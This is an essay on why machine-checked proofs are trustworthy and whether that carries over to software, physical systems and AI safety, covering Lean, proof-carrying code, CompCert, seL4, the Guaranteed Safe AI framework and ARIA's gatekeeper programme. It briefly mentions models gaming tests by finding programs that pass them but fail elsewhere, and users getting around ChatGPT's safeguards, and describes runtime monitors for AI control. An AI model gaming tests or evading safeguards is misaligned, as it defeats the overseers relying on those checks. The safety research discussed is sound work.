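# What makes formal mathematics checkable, and whether it carries over to code, science, forecasting and advice

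## What a machine-checked proof is and which features make it checkable

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in enough detail for a computer program to confirm every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the checking as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do it by hand, but there are so many steps that they leave it to software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 volunteers took about a day to certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that nobody had read the whole proof by then, and that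 on paper it would be too long for any person to check.

So a reader can now accept a proof that nobody has read. People who receive a computer program, a scientific result, a forecast or a piece of advice would like the same assurance. Whether they can have it depends on what provides it in mathematics, and we can see that in a very small proof.

### The parts of a formal proof

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of them count as sentences and what each sentence means. An axiom is a sentence accepted without proof. An inference rule lets one derive a new sentence from certain sentences already written down. The formal statement is the claim to be proved, written in the formal language so that definitions fix its meaning.

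A proof object is the complete low-level record of a proof, which a checker reads. People and AI systems seldom write proof objects themselves. They write a shorter script, which software called a proof assistant expands into a proof object. The proof assistant also helps the user write the script, and it passes the proof object to a small component called the kernel, which accepts or rejects it. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales. Its main shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which new proofs can use without proving the theorems again.

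### A proof in five lines

The example claim is "p implies p", written p → p, where p stands for any sentence. The system below has two axiom schemes and one inference rule. A scheme is a pattern, and every sentence made by filling in its capital letters is an axiom.

- K: A → (B → A)
- S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Modus ponens: from A and A → B, write down B

| Line | Formula | Reason |
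|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | S, with p for A, (p → p) for B, p for C |
| 2 | p → ((p → p) → p) | K, with p for A, (p → p) for B |
| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | modus ponens from lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | K, with p for A, p for B |
| 5 | p → p | modus ponens from lines 4 and 3 |

A checker tests line 1 by replacing every A in S with p, every B with (p → p) and every C with p, then comparing the result with the line, symbol by symbol. It tests lines 2 and 4 the same way, using K. For line 3, it splits line 1 at its main arrow and confirms that the part before the arrow is identical to line 2 and the part after it is identical to line 3. The same comparison shows that line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. Line 5 is the formal statement, so the proof is complete. A short program could do all of this, and so could a person who had never learned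 that the arrow means "implies".

If line 3 were (p → p) → (p → p), the checker would reject it, even though it is true, because it does not match the second half of line 1. The checker tests whether each line follows by the listed rules from the lines the author cites for it.

Matching symbols can establish truth only because someone has already checked that the two patterns are always true and that the rule preserves truth. K could fail only if A were true and B → A were false, but B → A is false only when A is false. S could fail only if A, A → B and A → (B → C) were all true and C were false, but the first three force C to be true. Modus ponens never leads from true sentences to a false one. Every line of every proof in this system is therefore true, however long the proof is and whatever sentence p stands for. Logicians call this property soundness, and *An Alternative Approach to Formal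 Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (Farmer, 2026) includes it in the definition of a formal logic.

The five lines are also a poor explanation. Hardly anyone will find p → p more convincing for having seen line 1. Farmer makes a similar complaint about proof assistants, that formal proofs are very good at certifying that something is true but often bad at conveying why.

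### Five features of the example

A reader need only read the claim, p → p, to know what the proof has established. This requires a statement that is both precise and short. If the statement were imprecise, the proof's last line would have nothing definite to match. For example, "this bridge is safe" doesn't specify which loads, for how long or at what risk, so two people could accept the same argument for it while believing different things. If a statement were precise but enormous, the reader would have to work through the statement instead of the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Just stating it in Lean currently requires more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

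Stating is not proving, either. Anybody can define the sentence 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and give it a name, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, and the software will raise no objection until someone offers a proof. (Whether a formal statement agrees with what its author meant is a separate matter, which the kernel does not settle.)

The checker in the example is small and only tests whether each line is an instance of K, an instance of S, or a step of modus ponens. Real kernels have more rules but work the same way. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* documents a proof assistant for arithmetic whose entire trusted checker is 234 lines of Python. Each entry in a proof object names a rule, and the checker compares the entry with what that rule permits. The programs that search for the proof can be large, clever or faulty, because the checker does not rely on them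 to be correct. The De Bruijn criterion, associated with the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is that proofs should be checkable by a program simple enough for people to inspect independently.

A 2026 audit of a related program, Lambda Lab, found that four defects together had let its interactive proof builder announce success for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, without a valid proof. The designers had treated the builder's own report of success as final. Peano Lab instead relies on a separate check of the finished proof object against the statement the user originally typed. Its tests include a forged "finished" proof that zero equals one, which the check must reject. How far a kernel itself deserves trust depends on its design and its history of bugs, but a person can at least investigate these in a kernel this small.

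Checking line 3 requires only lines 1 and 2. A proof a million times as long would take longer to check, but no single step would be harder to judge, and any error could be traced to a specific line. Referees of ordinary mathematical proofs lack these advantages. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves 99% certain. Their remaining doubt was not tied to any particular page, so they could not resolve it by rechecking one. Hales turned to a formal proof instead, which by his own account took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of script.

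Authors, like referees, can be unsure whether a proof is right. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had this doubt about a proof he had finished. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that the argument had so many connected parts that when he changed one parameter, it was hard to tell which parts would change and by how much. A gap in such an argument can be anywhere, and finding it requires keeping the whole argument in mind at once. Scholze asked whether the proof could be checked in Lean, and the attempt succeeded.

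Anyone can also rerun the comparison of the five lines, next year or on another machine, and get the same verdict. Otherwise, readers would have to trust whoever reported it. In practice, rerunning a check requires keeping track of software versions. New versions of Lean appear every month, so a standalone file of code that works on its author's machine may fail on someone else's, or on the author's own a year later. The Lean community therefore asks for a project that records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries the proof uses. For the Riemann Hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file.

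People disagree somewhat about what must be kept to replay a proof. Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* argues that complete derivations are too big to be worth storing, and that compact instructions are enough if anyone can rerun them to rebuild the derivation. In a comment under the post, Günter Rote objects that he does not want to depend on a single piece of software, and that every system should in the long run be able to output a simple proof object for independent programs to verify. He points out that such a record for the Kepler conjecture takes only about 100 megabytes when compressed. The Riemann certification went some way towards what Rote wanted, since several independent checkers read the exported file. Both approaches let a stranger repeat the check without the author's help, which is the important feature for comparison with other fields.

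Finally, the proof assumes nothing beyond K, S and modus ponens. If authors could add their own axioms, the other four features would be useless. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, demonstrates this with an axiom stating that a false proposition is true. One more line proves 2 = 5, and the kernel accepts it because the step from the axiom to the conclusion is valid. Bad axioms can also be hard to recognize. The idea that every property determines a set seemed harmless until 1901, when Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Hales describes two repairs that followed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo restricted which sets the axioms allow, and Russell proposed type theory, in which the expression that causes the paradox is a syntax error. Lean is built on a descendant of type theory.

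### The axioms that Lean allows

Lean's logic has many more rules than the toy system, but mathematicians who use it normally add only three axioms to them.

- propext, short for propositional extensionality, asserts that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- Quot.sound asserts that when one groups objects by some relation, any two objects that the relation links become equal in the resulting collection, which is called a quotient.
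- Classical.choice asserts that if a collection is known to have a member, one can take a member from it, even when nobody has said how to find one.

Quot.sound is the least familiar of these, though mathematicians use the idea constantly. One way to build the negative numbers is to let a pair of natural numbers stand for their difference. Then (3, 5) and (4, 6) both stand for −2, and Quot.sound lets mathematicians treat them as one number in a proof. Lecture slides by Lean Forward list the integers and the real numbers among the constructions that use quotients, and also state that choice implies the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false.

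The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems it cites. A reader can therefore check whether an author has added any others without searching through millions of lines. Isak Colboubrani, who collected examples on the Lean users' forum, gives 1 + 1 = 2 as a theorem that needs no axioms, along with cases that need one axiom and cases that need all three (Colboubrani, 2025). According to Xataka, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis depends only on the standard three.

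Other names in the list are a warning. An author who wants to postpone part of a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. If `sorryAx` is in the list, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished. Axioms that record a reliance on Lean's compiler mean that the proof depends on much more software than the kernel. Any other entry is an assumption that somebody added, and according to the official guide to validating a proof in Lean, the theorem is valid only relative to that assumption. The command lists what a proof assumed but cannot show whether the assumptions were good ones. According to the manual, Lean has no means of checking whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

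### What it would mean for checking to carry over

Another field may have one of the five features without the others, so it makes sense to ask about each separately. Each answer can take one of four forms.

An exact analogue works in the other field as it does in mathematics. For example, a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order goes through the same kernel as a proof about prime numbers. A partial analogue works the same way, but only for part of what needs checking. Anyone can rerun a program's tests and see the same results, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A substitute does some or all of the same job by a different method. No one can check a 70% chance of rain tomorrow line by line, but a long record will show how often it rained after forecasts of 70%. It helps to keep substitutes apart from analogues because the record is evidence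 about the forecaster, and tomorrow's forecast may still be a bad one. In some cases there may be neither an analogue nor a substitute, as when a patient who chose one of two treatments cannot find out how the other would have gone.

There are roughly three views on whether the method carries over to other fields. The first is that it extends to whatever can be stated formally. Its supporters can cite de Moura (2026), who reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI system converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The second is that mathematics is reliable because its objects are exactly what their definitions make them, so proofs cannot give the same reliability to claims about the world, whose objects are not fixed by definitions. The third is that other fields can also earn a reader's trust, but only through their own kinds of checks,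 such as repeated experiments and scored forecasts.

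## The case that such checking can be carried to any claim stated formally

Supporters of the first view argue that if someone can state a claim in a formal language and prove it there, anyone else can check the proof, whatever the claim is about. Lean's kernel compares symbols with rules, and it would work the same way if the symbols stood for machine instructions or the load on a power line instead of numbers.

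The argument relies on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, observe that programs that search for proofs tend to be large and ugly. Results by Gödel and Turing imply that no prover of limited size is general enough, so developers keep adding features. A checker doesn't need those features. Anyone who wants assurance can therefore leave the hard part to a stranger, even a careless or dishonest one, provided the product comes with a certificate, which is extra material that makes it easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, carry this idea as far as they can, proposing that people require safety proofs even from AI systems whose workings nobody understands.

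### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement in the 1990s for users who want to run a program inside the core of an operating system, where it will be fast but where a mistake could corrupt the whole system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the operating system require a proof with each program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the general method.

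1. The host publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each, and it states what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it ends.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program into one logical sentence, called the verification condition. If that sentence has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the sentence and sends the proof along with the program.
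4. The host works out the sentence again from the program it received and runs a small checker on the proof. If the proof passes, the host can run the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

For example, a program might have two instructions. The first copies into register 1 the word of memory after the one that register 0 points to. The second returns. The host guarantees that register 0 will point to a pair of integers at the start, and requires that register 1 hold an integer at the end. The procedure works backwards from the end. Before the return, register 1 must hold an integer, so before the copy, the second word must be readable by the program and must be an integer. Adding the host's guarantee as a premise gives the verification condition that if register 0 points to a pair of integers, the second word is readable and is an integer. This is one of the host's rules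 about pairs, so the proof is very short.

Suppose someone alters the program on its way to the host, so that it copies the third word. The host then computes a sentence about the third word, which the attached proof does not prove. The rules allow no other proof of that sentence, so the host rejects the program. Necula points out that an altered program can occasionally pass the check, but only when it is also safe. A digital signature would be weaker protection, because it identifies who wrote the program, and trusted people make mistakes.

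For a loop, the supplier must also state an invariant, a fact that holds at the start of every pass. Necula's main example is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list, and its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The checker confirms that the invariant holds when the loop begins and that any pass preserves it, so it holds on every pass, however long the list is.

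How much must the host still trust? Appel and colleagues tried to build the smallest useful checker and count its lines. They also removed the host's rules about pairs and lists from what the host has to accept, and defined safety directly in terms of the processor, a Sparc. Their theorem is that a given program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes outside a permitted range of memory. To state it, they describe each instruction as a relation between the state of the machine before and after, where a state consists of the contents of the registers, r, and of the memory, m. A forbidden action has no "after" state. The definition of safety is then:

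safe(p): for all r, m and s, if program p sits in m at address s, and r says that execution starts at s, then every state reachable from (r, m) has a next state.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be correct. Theirs comes to 2,668 lines.

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
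| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Checking program, in C | 803 |

For comparison, Appel and colleagues cite trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines for Java virtual machines, which were also used to run strangers' code. They also cite a rate of one security bug per 3,000 lines in the first Java-enabled browsers. At that rate, a Java virtual machine would contain between 17 and 67 such bugs, and their own trusted base would contain about one. They admit that line counts are a crude measure, but the difference is too large to depend on the details.

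About 70% of those lines belong to the logic and the statement of the theorem, and only 30% to the program that checks. Stating "this program is safe" takes more than a thousand lines about what a Sparc processor does, whereas "two plus two is four" needs no such description. Those lines have to be right because, as Appel and colleagues write, "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." So proof-carrying code keeps the small checker and the closed set of rules almost unchanged, but the statement is now so long that a careful reader needs days to read it. The description of the processor is the same for every program, though, so people have to read it only once.

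### A compiler and an operating system

Proofs about small programs would not persuade many engineers. The best evidence comes from two pieces of software of realistic size.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine code. Xavier Leroy, who led its development, describes it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). The central theorem is that if CompCert produces machine code from a source program whose behaviour is well defined, the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. Like proof-carrying code, parts of CompCert check an answer instead of verifying the procedure that produced it. For example, an unverified procedure decides which values to keep in which registers, and a verified checker then inspects the result.

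Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. When two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert they found such errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover, and about six processor-years of testing found none in the version then under development. This is strong evidence because the testers had not written CompCert and their method did not depend on its proof. The same method found errors in the other compilers, so a weak test cannot explain the difference.

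The second example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code meets an abstract specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, says that verified components including seL4 later withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

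The proof took a lot of work, though. It has about 200,000 lines for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At the same ratio, a system of a million lines would need a proof of 23 million lines. It may need even more, since Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly as systems grow. For most of the field's history, this was the practical reason so little software came with a proof.

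### Software that AI systems write and prove

AI has reduced the work of writing proofs without changing what anyone has to trust, because the checker applies the same rules to a proof script from a language model as to one from Klein's team. The verified version of zlib that de Moura described is one result, and broader measurements are now available.

Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program for each one and prove that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs. Dafny and Verus leave most of the proving to an automatic solver and accept its result, whereas Lean requires a proof object that its kernel can check. The success rate was therefore highest where the most software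 had to be trusted, although the tasks also differed between the systems. The results date from September 2025 and are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Most of these tasks are small, and each came with a written specification, which a large system lacks. Ammann argues that AI systems now produce software much faster than people can verify it, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a full proof for that toolkit would take about 370,000 lines, which no person would write, though an AI system might.

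There is also reason to expect progress, because companies could use proof checkers to train their models, as David Dalrymple suggests in an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A model trained with tests can find a program that passes them but fails on other inputs. A checker that accepts only programs proved correct on every input leaves less room for this, provided that the specification correctly describes what the program should do.

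### Guaranteed safe AI

CompCert's theorem is about programs, which are already formal objects. Tegmark and Omohundro make the bolder claim that people can model physical and even social systems precisely enough to prove which actions are safe, and they call this the only path to safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a framework with three components.

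- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters to safety, and where the modellers are unsure it should allow for too much rather than too little. Without it, one could prove things about the system's outputs but nothing about their consequences.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, including how much risk. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the public to settle this by deliberation. A rule such as "never harm a person" needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it, and they concede that neither is easy.
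- The verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification, given the world model. At best this is a proof that covers every input. It could also be a proven ceiling on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a ceiling as the computer runs for longer.

In Lean's terms, the verifier is the kernel, the specification is the formal statement, and the world model is a very long list of extra axioms.

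Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot do this job. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. This record is weaker evidence than they suggest that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Their own worry is that the record holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

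They cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models, measured materials and generous safety margins, without formal proofs, so the precedent supports using world models more than it supports the verifier.

### Dickson's objection and the reply

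In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs about software work. He objects that a proof is about symbols, and that a proof about a model of the world does not cover the world itself. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the descent or about a short circuit in the computer running it. By the figures Dickson cites, roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would then have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

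Dickson doubts that better models will arrive in time to solve this problem. He argues that to know whether a new virus is dangerous, we would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading effort simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need accurate starting data, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a flawless proof that a DNA synthesizer is safe, a buyer would still have to check whether the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

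Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework who now directs the British programme that grew out of it, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She grants that every guarantee is relative to a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can be true without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the actual temperature, and the conclusion of a proof that uses only this bound holds if the bound does. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. It doesn't need complete starting data either. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds, in a comment on Dickson's essay, that the framework never depended on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of failure.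 This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but it helps Tegmark and Omohundro less, because they did write of precise models.

Ammann's second answer is to monitor the model in use. A monitor compares incoming measurements with what the model permits, and the system switches to a simpler, more cautious controller if they disagree. In one design, the verifier only has to confirm that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the AI's next couple of actions. If it could not, the cautious controller takes over at once. The proof then only has to cover a few steps, so a small error in the model has less time to grow.

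One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, calls the hope of useful over-approximations laughable and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second objection is wrong because the guarantee is conditional. The theorem has the form "if the world stays within these bounds, harm is this unlikely", and the monitor detects when the world leaves those bounds. The checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the bounds, but the bounds themselves depend on measurement and experience, as they do in any other engineering.

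Whether useful bounds exist has to be settled case by case, and the virus shows how hard that can be. Ammann would avoid simulating a body by comparing every protein that the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and would reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, had already objected that proofs about the safety of DNA would need biology and quantum chemistry wildly beyond the state of the art, and Ammann concedes that her own plan is still too hard for current capabilities. An over-approximation is also sound only for the routes to harm that its designers thought of. A model of how viruses enter cells does not cover a route that Dickson had mentioned, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR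 to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Ammann herself considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for anything that depends on what particular individuals will do. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and the behaviour isn't chaotic.

### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI systems, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

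The plan has since changed. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. It moved the money into tools for modelling and proof, then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than expected and that it could no longer assume high-risk systems would stay out of public reach. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

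None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a physical system, so the change of plan does not confirm Dickson's objection, but the programme will now produce less evidence against it. The physical projects already under way, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end, but the new money goes to software, where Dickson agrees that proofs work. His question about the machine on the bench also remains open. Ammann proposed answering it with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware in her 2025 reply, but her 2026 thesis still lists it among the problems that need research.

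ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme runs until the end of 2027. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the current call is for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, using AI to attempt proofs that would not be feasible without it. The latest round closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due on 30 November. Each team must state its assumptions about attackers, and a separate team will then try to break the verified software.

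## The case that the reliability of mathematics cannot be exported

Long before anyone had verified a compiler, critics argued that proofs could never make programs reliable in the way they make mathematics reliable. Some attributed the reliability of mathematics to its readers, who question and rework a theorem until they trust it. Others attributed it to the subject matter, since a definition fully determines an algorithm but not a physical machine. Either argument could succeed even if the other failed.

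### Theorems and their readers

The American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the argument about readers in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The argument has five steps.

1. A proof does not by itself give mathematicians much confidence in a theorem, because published proofs are often wrong.
2. Confidence comes from what readers do with the proof. They retell it in their own terms, generalise it, use the theorem in other proofs and connect it with other fields.
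3. Readers take this trouble only over results that are simple and interesting enough to hold their attention.
4. Verifications of programs are long and shallow, so nobody will read them, let alone rework them.
5. Verifications therefore cannot earn confidence as theorems do. People can only believe them blindly or not at all.

Good historical evidence supports the first two steps. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for anyone to find its fatal flaw. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had solved the Riemann Hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. The history of forcing, a technique Paul Cohen used in set theory in 1964, shows how readers build confidence. Hardly anyone understood it at first. Other mathematicians then recast it in algebraic terms, connected it to familiar ideas in logic and generalised it, and by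 1979 graduate students were routinely learning it.

For the fourth step, De Millo and colleagues printed one condition, some twenty lines of dense symbols, from the verification of a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform. They also doubted that anyone could assemble a large verification from small ones, since changing one line of a program can break it in ways nobody predicts. Even if someone built an automatic verifier and fed it a real program, they wrote, "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

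The journal printed readers' letters that November, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Several readers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or doesn't, whatever "a general election" might decide. W. D. Maurer answered the fourth step by pointing out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that programmers simply trust the compiler. He also explained how to divide a large verification. If a program has a main part and n subroutines, one proves each subroutine correct once, and the proof of the main part relies on those results. That makes n + 1 separate proofs, and changing one subroutine leaves most of them intact.

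Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) compared the predictions with what had happened since. Researchers had produced machine-checked proofs of the four colour theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, each 30,000 to 75,000 lines long, and Leroy's team had verified CompCert. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate of 2,000 pages for a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, and had called the length of a proof from first principles nearly inconceivable. Asperti and colleagues replied that a formal proof can cite other theorems, as an ordinary proof does, so nobody has to write out every step from the axioms.

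One of the 1979 examples even supports the other side. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then obtained the American result, and the Japanese group stepped back to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues took this as evidence that a proof settles little. But if both groups had written formal proofs from the same consistent axioms, a kernel would have rejected at least one of them and identified the line where it failed.

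Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that successes like CompCert do not address De Millo and colleagues' central claim. On their reading, that claim was that mechanical checking is not what makes mathematics trustworthy, not that such checking fails. On this view, trust comes from readers, so a proof without readers has none, however many machines accept it.

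This reading is generous to De Millo and colleagues, who wrote that program verification was "bound to fail" and that they couldn't see how it would affect anyone's confidence. Engineers have since put seL4 in a crewed helicopter. Lipton, one of the three, has had to answer for the paper's tone. He took the title of *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) from a complaint that reached him through the editor of an anthology of classic papers.

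The narrower claim is harder to dismiss, but it leaves out the checker. Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, but people do read kernels, argue about their rules, write rival versions and attack them with forged proofs. De Millo and colleagues described mathematicians testing theorems in the same way, and confidence in a kernel extends to every proof it accepts. Readers therefore need not choose between blind faith and disbelief. However, a kernel does not replace everything readers used to do, because it cannot check whether a theorem is sensible. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, anyone who worked through a proof line by line also noticed that in passing.

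### Algorithms and running programs

The philosopher James Fetzer also thought that program verification could not deliver what it promised, but he rejected the argument about readers. According to Barwise's 1989 account of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer regarded a published proof as only a sketch. In Fetzer's view, the real proof is a complete formal one, and readers judge whether the sketch corresponds to such a proof. His own objection concerned what a formal proof can be about.

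In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is not even theoretically possible. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes physical events when a machine runs it. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had claimed that one can in principle deduce from a program's text every consequence of running it. Fetzer accepted this for algorithms. Axioms and definitions fix everything about an abstract object, so a deduction about it can be conclusive. But people know how a physical machine behaves only from observation, so a conclusion about the machine can be no more certain than those observations.

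Suppose, for example, a program adds 2 and 2 and keeps the result in a register. We can prove from the definition of the "add" instruction that the register will hold 4, which is 100 in binary. But if a defect leaves the register's last bit stuck at 1, it will hold 101, which is 5. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't describe this machine. Similarly, Appel's safety theorem covers any chip that fits its description of a Sparc processor, but no proof can show that a particular chip does.

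Many of the replies were furious, but Barwise collected the thoughtful ones. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young observed that one can describe a computer down to its logic gates. At that level, they argued, the difference between a physical gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter, and anyone who denied the connection would also have to give up physical science. They wanted accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor had asked to put the quarrel in perspective, blamed verifiers for overselling their work and Fetzer for misjudging what a proof contributes. A proof rules out certain kinds of error, so it is evidence that the program will run correctly, though a single failure could still show that it doesn't.

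Peter Ladkin thought a few lines were enough to refute the claim that verification is impossible. In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) argued that a specification may be logically equivalent to "true", in which case every program provably meets it. This does not refute what Fetzer wrote in 1988. He denied that proofs could guarantee a program's performance, and a proof that a program meets an empty specification guarantees nothing about how it will perform.

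Barwise thought Fetzer's opponents had conceded too much by calling verification a science. He thought it could be applied mathematics, whose conclusions about the world are all conditional, like the guarantees that Ammann defends. Mathematicians can prove what a program will do if the machine fits the model, but they usually need experience to tell whether it fits. Barwise called confusing a model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification, and found the verifiers more prone to it than Fetzer was. He added that models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines and know how they work.

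Fetzer was therefore right that a proof cannot establish what a chip will do. His practical conclusion, that there is little to gain from trying, also depends on a wide gap between model and machine, which people can measure. Yang's team did so, in effect, when they ran CompCert's output on real computers and found no errors that they could blame on the verified parts. A processor is a favourable case because, unlike a virus, it is built and tested to match a written description.

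The same uncertainty affects mathematics once computers check it. Lean's kernel is a program running on a physical machine, and a stuck bit could make it accept an invalid proof. Repeating the check on other machines is very likely to expose the error, and the theorem's truth doesn't depend on any of them. But passengers on an aircraft care about how the particular computer running its control software behaves.

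People may also forget the "if". The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling exceptions because verified programs should not have run-time errors. De Millo and colleagues quoted them and called this the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse it fails. In the case of the stuck bit, a verified program would meet a situation that its proof had ruled out and would have no code for dealing with it.

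### The regress

Even a perfect machine would leave another gap, between what people want and what the specification requires. In his 1979 letter, Joshua Turner complained that a verifier could show only that one encoding of a specification does the same thing as another, not that either was what anyone had wanted. Kallel and El Louadi have turned this complaint into a general argument, which they call the grounding regress. They trace it to Fetzer, although it is about meaning rather than hardware.

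The argument concerns faithfulness, which is agreement between a formal statement and the informal claim it should express. Let Q be an informal question and S a formal statement of it. Proving that S is faithful to Q requires a second formal version of Q, S′. A kernel can check a proof that S and S′ are equivalent, but that helps only if S′ is itself faithful to Q. A third formalization would have the same problem, so someone eventually has to judge, without a proof, that a formal statement means the same thing as Q.

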